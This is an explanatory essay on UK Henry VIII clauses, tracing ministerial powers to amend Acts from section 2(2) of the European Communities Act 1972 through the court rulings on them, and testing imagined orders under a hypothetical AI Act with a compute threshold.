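# Henry VIII clauses and AI law: amending statutes by ministerial order, from the European Communities Act 1972 to 2026

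## Henry VIII clauses and the problem of keeping AI law up to date

A Henry VIII clause is a provision in an Act of Parliament that lets a minister amend or repeal Acts by order, without a new Act. British ministers have had such powers since the nineteenth century. The most heavily used was probably section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972, through which ministers wrote European obligations into British law. In April 2026 Parliament added a Henry VIII clause aimed at artificial intelligence to the Online Safety Act 2023, as section 216A.

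Henry VIII clauses are attractive for AI law because they let ministers amend Acts quickly. AI capabilities change within months, and a major Act can take years. But an order gets far less scrutiny than an Act, so a power wide enough to keep up with AI may also be wide enough for ministers to make AI law largely on their own.

### Acts and statutory instruments

An Act begins as a bill, in either House. UK Parliament's *Bill stages* gives the sequence: a first reading with no debate, a second reading on the general principles, committee and report stages at which members can change the text, and a third reading at which the House decides whether to approve the bill. The other House then repeats the process, the two Houses agree on one text, and Royal Assent makes it law. The committee and report stages matter most here, because members can strike out a duty or narrow a definition, and the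 government has to win the vote or give way.

Acts of Parliament are primary legislation. Secondary (or "delegated") legislation is law that ministers or other bodies make under a power given by an Act, usually through a statutory instrument. According to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide from the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament, these instruments make up most of the UK's general public law because Parliament lacks the time and capacity to legislate in such technical detail. A court can quash an instrument that exceeds the power it was made under (in legal terms, one that is ultra vires).

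The Act that grants a power also specifies how Parliament will check its use. According to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*, about three quarters of instruments go through the negative procedure. The minister usually signs the instrument and then lays it before Parliament, and it stays law unless either House votes to annul it, normally within 40 days. The government controls the Commons timetable and need not make time for that vote. The Commons last annulled an instrument this way in 1979.

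Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the instrument, usually in draft. In the Commons, a temporary committee of 16 to 18 MPs, most of them not experts in the subject, normally debates it for at most 90 minutes and often for much less. The full House then votes without further debate. The Hansard Society says the process normally takes four to six weeks. In an urgent version of the procedure, the instrument takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. Ministers made coronavirus lockdown rules this way.

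The super-affirmative procedure adds a stage before the usual approval by both Houses. The *Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* say that the minister lays a draft and then has to wait 60 days while committees, either House and outsiders comment. The minister must "have regard to" what they say, but can consider an objection and still proceed with the same text.

With a handful of exceptions, Parliament cannot amend an instrument under any of these procedures. It can only accept or reject the whole instrument, and it almost always accepts. According to *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, Parliament had rejected 16 instruments since 1950, out of more than 169,000.

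### What counts as a Henry VIII clause

Secondary legislation normally ranks below every Act. New Zealand's official guidance on legislation, LAC's *Chapter 15*, treats this as the general rule and the Henry VIII clause as an exception that Parliament has to enact expressly. *Why Henry VIII clauses should be consigned to the dustbin of history* (Gordon, 2015) quotes a Lords committee's 1992–93 definition, which covers any power to amend or repeal primary legislation by subordinate legislation, "with or without further Parliamentary scrutiny".

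An ordinary power fills a gap in the Act. The Online Safety Act, for instance, puts extra duties on certain categories of online service but leaves ministers to set the thresholds for those categories in regulations. If Parliament had written those thresholds into the Act, ministers would have needed a Henry VIII clause to change them. The label therefore depends partly on where the drafter put the number, and the Hansard Society is right that it is better to ask what a power can do. A Henry VIII clause that only updates the name of a public body is harmless, while an ordinary power can greatly affect people's lives.

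Regulators' documents rank lower still. Some Acts let a regulator make binding rules, but those rules do not normally alter an Act. A code of practice sets out steps a company can take to comply with a duty, and guidance explains how the regulator understands the duty.

In December 2025 the government made cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to act against such offences proactively. The list of priority offences is in a schedule to the Act, so ministers used a Henry VIII power to amend it by regulations. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then had to revise six sets of documents, including codes, risk profiles and guidance (Ofcom, 2023, since updated). It confirmed the revisions on 25 June 2026, about six months after the law had changed.

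The name refers to the Statute of Proclamations 1539, which gave Henry VIII power to legislate by proclamation. It is more a complaint about executive power than a historical description, and it fits the statute loosely at best. The statute protected existing Acts and the common law, which a modern clause lets ministers change. UK Parliament's *Henry VIII clauses* refers only to the king's "supposed preference" for proclamations.

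Dennis Morris, in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2007), traces the first modern Henry VIII clause to the Local Government Act 1888. He reproduces Lord Rippon's account that only nine Acts had one by 1932, usually with a 12-month time limit. By the late 1980s such clauses were routine. One in the bill that became the Children Act 1989 let the Secretary of State "by order amend any provision" in a list of local authorities' duties towards children. Lord Simon of Glaisdale, a senior judge, called this "a constitutional outrage". Lord Mackay, the Lord Chancellor, replied that thinking about children's services was developing quickly, that parliamentary time was scarce, and that without the power the details would be "fossilized".

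People today make almost the same argument about AI as this one about children's services. Morris points out that ministers made no order under the clause until 1996, seven years after the Act passed. A government's statement that it will need to act quickly isn't much evidence that it will need to.

### The timing problem

The evidence is better for AI. The dates below show how long the Online Safety Act took. Those up to Royal Assent come from the *Chronology* (2025) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drew up for a public inquiry. The later ones come from *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing.

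| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2019 | White paper with the government's plans |
| 12 May 2021 | Draft bill |
| 17 March 2022 | Bill enters the Commons |
| 26 October 2023 | Royal Assent |
| March 2025 | Duties on illegal content take effect |
| July 2025 | Age-check duties take effect |
| Mid-2027 | Full implementation expected |

That is four and a half years from white paper to Act, and about eight years to full implementation.

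The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks for models to break into. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

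AISI went on to build harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and it took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, against none for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what the public versions will do when asked. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

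Scores on other tests rose at a similar pace. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so a model has to work out the goal for itself. When it launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

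AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would double about four times, to roughly 17 times its starting value, in the little over 19 months that the Online Safety Bill spent in Parliament. It would grow by 15 to 23% in the four to six weeks an affirmative instrument takes. These rough figures shouldn't be taken too literally. AISI says that its curve is not a forecast, newer models have already exceeded it, and no statute regulates "length of cyber task" as such. But the difference between the bill and the instrument would still be large even if the figures were well off.

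The comparison overstates how much time a Henry VIII clause saves, though. The Online Safety Act set up a whole new regime and was unusually contentious. In late 2022 the government dropped its provisions on "legal but harmful" content for adults and sent the bill back to committee. Parliament can move much faster when it wants to, and passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week. More importantly, the 19 months in Parliament were only about a fifth of the eight years. The rest was spent settling the policy beforehand and implementing it afterwards, and an order does little to shorten either stage.

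Orders can also be delayed. The regulations that set the thresholds for categories of service were the subject of a court case that concluded in August 2025, and Ofcom changed its plans after the judgment. It published the register of categorised services in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom's roadmap for the Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) quotes a letter in which the Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, had already told Ofcom of her "deep disappointment" at the delays. A Henry VIII clause can remove one cause of delay, the wait for a bill to be introduced and passed, but how much this helps depends on what needs changing.

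### What goes out of date, and three imagined orders

Suppose Parliament has passed an AI Act. Section 2 applies the Act to any "covered model", meaning one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Schedule 1 lists other kinds of system it covers. Part 2 requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to report serious incidents, and a regulator can fine those who don't.

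The compute threshold would probably go out of date first. Training compute is a stand-in for capability, and the relation between the two keeps shifting. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and that models did better on its ranges when they could use more computation during the task. A threshold based on training compute would miss much of the gain from computation used during the task. Definitions and lists go out of date when a new kind of product appears. For example, a definition written for chatbots that answer questions may not cover an agent that spends its user's money. Duties can go out of date too, especially a duty to run a particular test. The strongest models now score close to 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Penalties usually last longer,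 although a fixed maximum fine means less to a developer whose revenue has grown tenfold.

Three imagined orders cover this range, and each would amend the text of the AI Act. The threshold order changes a number:

> In section 2 (meaning of "covered model"), for "10²⁶" substitute "10²⁵".

The amendment changes only one character, but it would bring every developer whose largest model falls between the old and new figures under all the duties in Part 2. An order making the opposite change would release those developers from the duties.

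The scope order adds a kind of system and leaves the duties as they are:

> In Schedule 1 (other systems to which Part 2 applies), after paragraph 3 insert: "4. A system that acts for a user by operating software, accounts or payments without the user's approval of each step."

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must report by January 2027 on children's use of app stores, to help the Secretary of State decide whether to bring app stores within the Act.

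The new-power order goes furthest:

> After section 12 insert: "12A. (1) The regulator may by notice require a developer to stop training a covered model. (2) A person who continues the training in breach of a notice commits an offence, and is liable on conviction to imprisonment for up to five years."

A minister might want a power to halt training backed only by a fine, or might want to attach a prison sentence to a duty already in the Act. A given Henry VIII clause may permit one and rule out the other. Parliament has long worried about the creation of serious crimes by order. Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of the standard manual of parliamentary practice, lists it among the features that a joint committee identified in 1973 as marking an important power. In this example, the AI Act contained neither a power to stop training nor a prison sentence when it passed,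 so MPs would first see both in an instrument they could not amend.

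## Section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972: what it allowed and what it ruled out

The UK joined the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, in January 1973. British law then had to match a steady supply of European rules. Parliament did not want to pass an Act for each one, so section 2(2) of the *European Communities Act 1972* let ministers make the necessary changes by statutory instrument. The 1972 Act continued to operate until the end of 2020, eleven months after the UK left the EU (Cowie, 2023, *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023*, House of Commons Library briefing).

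The power mattered most for directives. A European regulation applied in Britain directly, through section 2(1), and usually needed no British legislation. A directive sets a result and leaves each member state to change its own law to reach it. Parliament sometimes did this by Act, but ministers implemented almost all directives by statutory instrument, according to another Commons Library paper, *How much legislation comes from Europe?* (Miller, 2010).

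### The wording of the power

The Crown could use the power by Order in Council, which ministers draft and the monarch formally approves. Any "designated Minister or department" could also use it. A further Order in Council designated the minister or department for a particular subject, with any conditions the government wanted to attach. For example, a minister designated for road vehicles could not use the power to rewrite food law.

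Section 2(2)(a) covered measures to implement an EU obligation of the UK, to enable someone else to implement it, or to enable people to exercise rights under the European treaties. Section 2(2)(b) was looser and covered "matters arising out of or related to" those obligations and rights. If a directive required safety tests for lifts, for example, paragraph (a) would cover a British duty to run the tests, while paragraph (b) might cover changes to an older lifts Act that the directive didn't mention but that no longer made sense alongside the new duty. The wording doesn't make clear how far "related to" extends, and the courts later had to decide.

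The Henry VIII clause is in section 2(4); neither paragraph of section 2(2) mentions amending Acts. Section 2(4) allowed an instrument to make any provision, "of any such extent", that "might be made by Act of Parliament". It also made other Acts, "passed or to be passed", take effect subject to section 2. The High Court confirmed in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002) that ministers could therefore amend Acts passed after 1972 as well as earlier ones.

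Section 2(4) made an exception for Part I of the 1972 Act, which contains section 2. This suggests that ministers could not use the section 2(2) power to widen that power. They could not remove the limits in Schedule 2 either, because section 2(4) reserved that for later Acts. Anyone copying the clause should copy these protections too, because otherwise a minister could make one order deleting the limits and a second doing what they had prohibited.

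### The four limits in Schedule 2

In *Provisions as to Subordinate Legislation*, a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, the MP Michael English traced the Schedule 2 limits to arguments about ministers' powers before and just after the Second World War. So the drafters were applying fairly standard worries about delegated power rather than designing the limits around Europe, which makes the limits easier to reuse.

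Ministers could not use section 2(2) to impose or increase a tax. If an AI statute had the same limit, it would probably prevent ministers from imposing a levy on developers to fund the regulator. It would be harder to say whether a fee that only covered the cost of inspecting a model was a tax.

An instrument made under section 2(2) could not contain a provision that took effect before the date the minister made the instrument. This limit concerned only when a provision took effect, so an order could require a developer to start testing a model it had already trained, but could not make the developer liable for having released the model untested before the order was made. Under the UK Parliament's standing orders, the committee that checks instruments also looks for backdating that the parent Act did not expressly authorise.

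Ministers could not use section 2(2) to give anyone "any power to legislate" by orders, rules or similar instruments, except for rules of procedure in courts and tribunals. This banned sub-delegation, which means using a delegated power to give someone else a power to make law.

Ministers could create new crimes under section 2(2), but none that carried more than two years in prison, or three months if tried in the magistrates' courts. The *European Communities Act 1972* as first passed also capped fines in those courts at £400, or £5 a day for fines calculated daily.

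Inflation soon eroded those sums. By the time of its repeal, the *European Communities Act 1972* had ceilings of £100 a day and "level 5 on the standard scale", the highest level on a general scale of fines. Parliament had set the £100 figure in 1977 and never raised it. It could raise the other ceiling by updating the scale, without amending the 1972 Act.

The government had no immediate use for the two-year maximum prison sentence. In Hansard's *European Communities Bill*, Earl Jellicoe listed the subjects on which he expected the power to be used, including egg marketing, medicines and crystal glass. Lord Beswick asked which of them would lead to two years in prison or a £400 fine, and then why the bill provided for such penalties. Jellicoe answered, "It could be necessary in the future".

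The limit on offences also had gaps that would matter a lot for AI. It covered only criminal offences, so it did not cap civil fines imposed by a regulator, even those set as a share of worldwide revenue. The limit on criminal fines applied only in the magistrates' courts, not in the Crown Court, which hears more serious cases. And because the words cover only a "new" offence, lawyers could argue over whether they restricted an order that raised the penalty for an existing one.

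Parliament later relaxed some of the limits for particular subjects. The annotations to the Act list six Acts that lifted the ceiling on offences, including the Criminal Justice Act 2003 and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, and a seventh that modified it. Two Acts lifted the ban on creating law-making powers, one lifted the ban on taxation, and none lifted the ban on backdating. This seems a sensible way to handle a limit that turns out too tight, because ministers have to ask for an exception in a bill, and members can refuse or narrow it.

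### What regulators could and could not get

Ministers and government departments held the section 2(2) power. An independent regulator like Ofcom could not hold it, because it is a statutory corporation outside any department. The ban on sub-delegation also stopped ministers from passing the power on. For example, a minister who no longer wanted to update a technical threshold could not have used a section 2(2) instrument to give a regulator the power to set the figure in its own rules.

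Paragraph 1(2) of Schedule 2 limited the ban in two ways. Ministers could modify an existing law-making power under other legislation, or extend it to "purposes of the like nature". They could also create a power to give directions on "matters of administration", because this did not count as a power to legislate.

If a regulator already had power to make rules on testing chatbots, for example, a minister could probably have extended that power to testing agents. A power to decide who may train large models would be much harder to describe as one of like nature.

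Regulators could still use their own powers to implement European measures. The closing words of section 2(2) allowed anyone exercising a statutory power to have regard to the UK's European obligations. The clearest example is in financial services, where Miller reports that the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, implemented most of one set of European measures through its own rules. But its power to make those rules came from a separate Act.

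### A choice of procedure

Paragraph 2 of Schedule 2 to the *European Communities Act 1972* let the government choose between the affirmative and negative procedures for each instrument. It did not tie the choice to the importance of the change, so a minister could rewrite part of an Act under the negative procedure, without a vote in either House. This is probably the easiest part of the 1972 model to improve for an AI power, since Parliament could require a vote whenever an instrument amends an Act.

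### Directives as the source of policy

The usual defence of section 2(2) is that ministers were implementing a policy that others had already settled. The European Commission proposed a directive, and the member states negotiated and adopted it, in later decades usually with the European Parliament. Ministers then had to fit British law to the directive.

The directive therefore worked as a purpose limit, which fixes what a power may be used for. Section 2(2) was worded very broadly, but the minister had to point to an actual European obligation or right each time. If a directive dealt with egg labelling, for example, someone challenging the regulations could compare the two texts and question how a new rule on slaughterhouses related to the directive.

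A domestic AI power would have no equivalent of an EU directive for ministers to implement. Parliament could allow ministers to amend the law "to keep pace with AI", but nobody would have written down what that requires. The minister would decide whether AI had changed, whether the law should change in response, and how.

A good reply to this defence is that directives often left real choices to ministers. A directive might leave open who would enforce the rules, what the penalties would be and whether to use optional exemptions. British legislation also sometimes went beyond what European law required, which Cowie and Miller both call "gold-plating". Ministers had also helped negotiate the directives, so the same government could argue for a policy in Brussels and then write it into British law, and MPs could not amend the text at either stage.

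The reply weakens the defence but doesn't defeat it. Ministers had a lot of freedom over how to implement a directive, but much less over whether to act and on what subject. A minister with a loosely worded power over AI would have a lot of freedom over all three.

Reliance on directives also makes section 2(2) a poor precedent for speed. Ministers could make an instrument quickly because the slow work of agreeing the policy had already been done, often over several years. We can learn from the record of section 2(2) that ministers can put an agreed policy into law without a new Act, but we can learn much less about how quickly they could work out a policy for a new kind of AI system.

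### References to documents "as amended from time to time"

When the EU amended a directive, the British regulations implementing it could become out of date. Suppose the regulations require a label to follow an annex to a directive, and the EU then amends the annex. If the regulations refer to the annex as it stood when the minister made them, the minister has to make new regulations to adopt the change.

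Parliament dealt with this through the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, which added paragraph 1A to Schedule 2 from January 2007. The paragraph applied to any subordinate legislation made for a section 2(2) purpose, even under another Act. If the legislation referred to an EU instrument, its maker could expressly provide that the reference meant that instrument "as amended from time to time", if they thought this "necessary or expedient". An EU amendment to the instrument then changed the effect of the British rule automatically.

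An AI Act could use the same device to follow an outside standard. Here is an imagined duty:

> A developer must test a covered model in accordance with the Frontier Testing Standard published by the AI Security Institute, as amended from time to time.

AISI could then replace a test with a harder one once the strongest models all pass it. The developer's legal duty would change on the day AISI published the new version, without a ministerial order, so this would be faster than any Henry VIII clause.

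The drawback is that whoever edits the standard in effect edits the law. That comes close to the sub-delegation that Schedule 2 banned, which is perhaps why Parliament gave the permission expressly. With EU instruments, the editors were public institutions in which the UK was represented, and they published every change. A private standards body, by contrast, may have AI companies on its committees and may charge people to read its standards. Paragraph 1A covered only EU instruments, so Parliament would need new wording to link an AI duty to any other document, and could choose whose documents to trust.

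What the outside standard controls would also matter. A new method for running a test would mean some extra work for the developer, but if the standard set the compute threshold, its editors would decide which companies had duties at all. There is a much stronger case for keeping that decision with ministers and Parliament.

### How much ministers used the power

The government presented section 2(2) as a modest provision. Geoffrey Rippon, the minister in charge of the bill, said in a speech quoted in Hansard's *General Implementation of Treaties* that the power was needed for "a miscellany of minor matters", such as markings on rough timber. A parliamentary question in Hansard (1972) refers to four instruments planned for that year and 12 for 1973, and the subjects Rippon listed in reply included wine, eggs and motor insurance.

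Use of the power then grew greatly. The 1980s figure below comes from a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), and the last row is the sum of Miller's counts for each parliamentary session.

| Period | Instruments | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 and 1973 (planned) | 16 | 8 a year |
| January 1984 to November 1988 | 149 | 30 a year |
| Sessions 1997–98 to 2008–09 | 1,834 | 150 a session |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Miller includes instruments made partly under another Act and leaves out local and devolved ones. But the fivefold rise between the last two rows is too large to be mostly the result of different counting methods. Miller calculates that the 1972 Act accounted for 9.1% of all instruments in those twelve sessions.

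The number of instruments is also a poor guide to importance. Ministers needed 26 instruments for a directive on vehicle noise and exhausts, but only one for a directive on workplace health and safety.

The scope of section 2(2) grew because the UK's European obligations grew. Miller lists 11 areas of European activity under the 1957 treaty. By 2003, treaty changes had added others, including the environment, consumer protection and energy. Parliament approved the main treaty changes by Act, but it did not have to amend section 2(2), which automatically covered any new obligations that followed. A power to keep up with AI would probably grow in a similar way as AI spread into more of the economy, but without treaty changes for Parliament to debate.

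Some of these instruments changed Acts, though most did not. Hansard's *Statutory Instruments* (1990) lists Acts that ministers had partly repealed under section 2(2) in recent sessions, including the Food Act 1984 and section 52 of the Sex Discrimination Act 1975.

Section 52 exempted acts done to safeguard national security, and a minister's certificate was conclusive proof that the exemption applied. In 1986 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case from Northern Ireland, that a certificate of this kind could not stop the courts from deciding a discrimination claim. Ministers then used section 2(2), a Henry VIII clause, to repeal part of section 52, which reduced their own power. They might not have done this without a European obligation.

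The Telecommunications (Licensing) Regulations 1997 are a closer parallel to AI. Ministers used them to amend the licensing provisions of the Telecommunications Act 1984 to implement a 1997 directive. Parliament had built a licensing system for a fast-moving technology, and thirteen years later ministers changed it without a new Act. But they were carrying out a scheme the EU had already agreed.

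### The clause rewritten for an AI Act

Suppose the imagined AI Act contained a version of section 2(2), with the European part replaced:

> 40. (1) A designated Minister may by regulations make provision—
> (a) for keeping the duties in Part 2 effective as the capabilities of AI systems change, or
> (b) for dealing with anything arising out of or related to those duties.
>
> (2) The regulations may do anything that an Act could do, including amending any other Act, whenever passed, and this Act apart from this section and Schedule 2.
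>
> (3) Schedule 2 (limits on this power) applies.

Schedule 2 is assumed here to repeat the four limits from 1972, with the ceilings as they stood at repeal, and to leave ministers the same choice between the negative and affirmative procedures.

The threshold order, which lowers the figure in section 2 from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, passes easily. It imposes no tax, creates no offence and gives nobody the power to make law. A minister could argue that developers now get dangerous capabilities from less training compute, so the old figure misses models that Parliament meant to cover.

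An order raising the figure to 10²⁷ might well pass too. The minister would argue that the regulator was wasting its time on harmless models and that the duties would be more effective if they covered fewer companies. Under the real section 2(2), a directive that fixed the threshold at 10²⁵ would have left the minister little room for either argument.

The scope order, which brings in agents that operate software, accounts or payments without approval of each step, also passes. In the European version, the minister would have needed a directive that covered such systems or was at least closely related to them. In the AI version, the minister only has to conclude that agents are a change in capabilities to which the duties should respond. That is a reasonable reading of paragraph (a), and probably what Parliament would want from the clause. There would be more doubt if Part 2 already carried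 a five-year prison sentence, because the order would expose a new group of developers to that sentence and a court might have to decide whether this created a new offence.

The new-power order fails as drafted because its five-year sentence exceeds the two-year limit. The minister could fix this by reducing the sentence to two years, or by dropping the offence and letting the regulator impose a civil fine of any size.

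The power to halt training would probably be allowed. A notice telling one developer to stop training one model is a decision about a particular case, not legislation, so the ban on sub-delegation would not apply. (A notice telling every developer to stop training models of a certain kind would look much more like a rule, and might not be allowed.) A minister could therefore give a regulator the power to stop individual training runs, backed by up to two years in prison, through an instrument that became law without a vote in either House.

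Under the original section 2(2), the minister could have halted training only if the halt was at least related to a European obligation. The rewritten clause keeps all four limits but gives ministers a much wider power, because "keeping the duties effective" constrains them far less than a directive did.

A drafter could fix most of this by cutting paragraph (b) and limiting subsection (2) to amendments of section 2 and Schedule 1, which contain the threshold and the list of systems. Ministers could still make the threshold order and the scope order, but would need a new Act to get the power to halt training.

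## How courts have read powers to amend Acts of Parliament

People affected by an order that amends an Act can ask a court to rule that it is ultra vires, meaning beyond the minister's powers. Judges upheld regulations made under section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972 in three well-known cases, all of which involved a European directive. They ruled against ministers in two later cases about purely domestic powers, which are closer to the powers an AI Act would contain.

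### Thoburn and the power to amend later Acts

Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer in Sunderland, had scales that weighed only in pounds and ounces. In March 2000 an inspector struck out the official stamps on them, so Thoburn could no longer lawfully use them for trade, but he kept doing so. That July a council officer bought bananas from him, and the council prosecuted him. In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), the High Court heard his appeal together with those of four other traders.

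The Weights and Measures Act 1985 let traders use either pounds or kilograms. A European directive, as amended in 1989, allowed the UK to keep pounds for loose goods only until the end of 1999. In 1994 ministers used section 2(2) to amend the 1985 Act to match. From 1 January 2000, a price per pound could appear only next to a more prominent metric price.

The traders relied on implied repeal, the rule that when two Acts conflict, the later one overrides the earlier. They argued that by protecting the pound in 1985, Parliament had partly repealed the 1972 power, so ministers could no longer use it to remove that protection. If that were right, a Henry VIII clause could amend only Acts already on the statute book when Parliament passed the clause, which would seriously limit any power meant to keep up with technology.

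Lord Justice Laws rejected the argument. He saw no conflict between a power to amend future Acts and those Acts themselves, because a later Parliament can state in an Act that the power does not apply to it. He also said the traders' rule would be arbitrary. The 1985 Act consolidated older law, and its wording on pounds and kilograms was identical to that of a 1963 Act. Under the traders' rule, ministers could have amended those words in the 1963 Act, but not once Parliament had re-enacted them in 1985.

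The 1985 Act had its own, narrower Henry VIII clause, which let ministers remove units of measurement from a schedule, except the mile, foot, inch, gallon and pint. In a less noticed change, the 1994 regulations also cut that list of protected units to the pint. Ministers thus used a wide power in one Act to loosen the limits on a narrow power in another. Section 40 of the imagined AI Act, which rewrites section 2(2) for AI, protects its own limits from this but would let ministers loosen limits in any other Act.

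Laws also gave the traders a broader answer. He thought some Acts are "constitutional" because they set the general relationship between citizen and state or change the scope of fundamental rights. His examples included Magna Carta, the Bill of Rights 1689, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the 1972 Act itself. Parliament can repeal such an Act only in express words, or in words so specific that it must have meant to repeal it.

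The status of Laws's idea is unsettled. The paper *Constitutional Statutes* argues that judges, legislators and ministers have widely accepted it. But when litigants used it in 2023 to defend trading rights under the Acts of Union, the legal commentator Green (2023) described the Supreme Court as "unimpressed". If Laws was right, a general power to amend "any other Act" would probably not let a minister rewrite the Human Rights Act to suit an AI regulator. This is an inference, because he was discussing repeal by later Acts rather than by orders. A careful drafter would list the Acts that ministers may not amend.

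The traders also argued that ministers should only use Henry VIII powers for minor changes. They quoted the Solicitor General, who had told MPs in 1972 that the amendments would be "of a small, minor and insignificant kind". Laws noted that courts read these powers narrowly where there is doubt, but he found section 2(2) perfectly clear. He also refused to enforce the Solicitor General's assurance, writing that if a minister gives the House a false impression, "the cost and the sanction are political". The traders lost, although Laws called it "lamentable" that the offences depended on such complicated cross-references.

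### How far "related to" stretched

*Thoburn* concerned a change that the directive required. Ministers' powers are less clear where a directive gave them a choice, or where they wanted to go somewhat beyond it.

Animal argued that a design registered by its rival, the sunglasses maker Oakley, was invalid because Oakley had published it too early. The old British law had no grace period for early publication, but a new European directive did. The directive also let member states keep their old rules for designs already on the register, and the minister used that option in regulations under section 2(2). If the regulations were invalid on this point, the new law would apply and Oakley would keep its design.

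Peter Prescott QC, the judge at first instance, ruled for Oakley. According to *Animal Crackers* (2005), a lawyer's blog post on the case, he thought section 2(2) gave the minister a very narrow discretion. One question on appeal, listed in ICLR's *Oakley Inc v Animal Ltd* (2006), was whether keeping the old law was a policy change significant enough to need an Act. The Court of Appeal held in October 2005 that no Act was needed and that a minister could choose an option the directive offered. According to the case summary *Oakley Inc v Animal Ltd and others*, Lord Justice Waller added that the primary objective of any section 2(2) regulations must be to bring into force laws the UK had agreed to by treaty.

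TVCatchup streamed live television over the internet, funded by advertising. ITV and other broadcasters sued it for breach of copyright, and TVCatchup replied that ministers had exceeded section 2(2) when they amended the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. In 2011 Mr Justice Floyd rejected this argument, saying the amendment was "closely and naturally related to the purpose of the Directive" (quoted by the law firm Wedlake Bell, 2013). New Law Journal's *Copyright—European Union* (2011) reports his view that courts should not read section 2(2)(b) narrowly, and that it could cover provisions not strictly needed to implement a directive. The litigation continued, and in 2015 the Court of Appeal sent the European Court a further question about whether a defence for cable retransmission also covered internet streaming, according to 8 New Square's *ITV v TVCatchup [2015] EWCA Civ 204* (2015).

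Section 40(1)(b) of the imagined Act copies the words "arising out of or related to". On Floyd's approach, a rule that developers must keep records of their safety tests would be closely and naturally related to the duty to run them, but a rule about paying authors for training data would not be, even though it concerned the same companies and models.

*Oakley* suggests another way to draft the power. Parliament could set the options in the Act, for example by letting the minister choose a compute threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. The minister would then choose from a range that Parliament had debated, much as the minister in *Oakley* chose from a range that the member states had negotiated.

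### The residence test for legal aid

The Supreme Court considered a domestic power in R (Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor (2016). The Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 listed the kinds of legal problem for which people could get civil legal aid. It let the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, add, vary or omit services on the list by order.

In 2014 the Lord Chancellor put forward a draft order with a residence test for legal aid. With some exceptions, applicants would need to be lawfully resident in the UK and to have lived there lawfully for 12 months at some point. The government argued that withholding services from everyone else was a way to vary or omit them. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Act rationed legal aid by the type of problem and the applicant's need and means. Excluding people because of where they had lived was a completely different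 kind of test, and it served a purpose that the Act did not have.

The Court of Appeal later set out Lord Neuberger's reasoning at length in *National Council for Civil Liberties v Secretary of State* (2025). He adopted a textbook's test of whether the order falls "within the class of action that Parliament must have contemplated". He also agreed that very general wording makes it more likely that an order could fit the literal words and still be something Parliament never had in mind. Ministers often ask for broad wording because they think it is safer, but this suggests they are at least partly wrong.

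The imagined AI Act sorts models by training compute. Suppose a minister lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for foreign-owned developers only. There may be good security reasons for this, and the order would literally amend the definition of "covered model". But it would start sorting models by who owns the developer, and a court could well find that this needed an Act of Parliament.

### Liberty and the meaning of "serious"

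The ruling on protest law is probably the most useful for AI, because it concerned a power to redefine a phrase. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the police can impose conditions on a march or assembly if they reasonably believe it may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Anyone who knowingly breaks the conditions commits an offence. In 2022 Parliament gave the Home Secretary a Henry VIII power to make provision "about the meaning" of that phrase, including by defining any aspect of it. The minister in charge of the bill told MPs that the threshold would be "clarified, not changed".

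In January 2023 the government tried to lower the threshold for "serious" disruption through amendments to another bill, but the House of Lords voted them down on 7 February. The government then put much the same text into regulations, which both Houses approved and which came into force on 15 June. Under the regulations, disruption in several common situations, such as a blocked road, counted as serious if it was "more than minor".

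Liberty, a civil liberties group, went to court eight days later. It argued that the power did not let the minister depart from the ordinary meaning of the words or lower the threshold for police action. The High Court agreed in *National Council for Civil Liberties v Secretary of State* (2024) and quashed the regulations that May.

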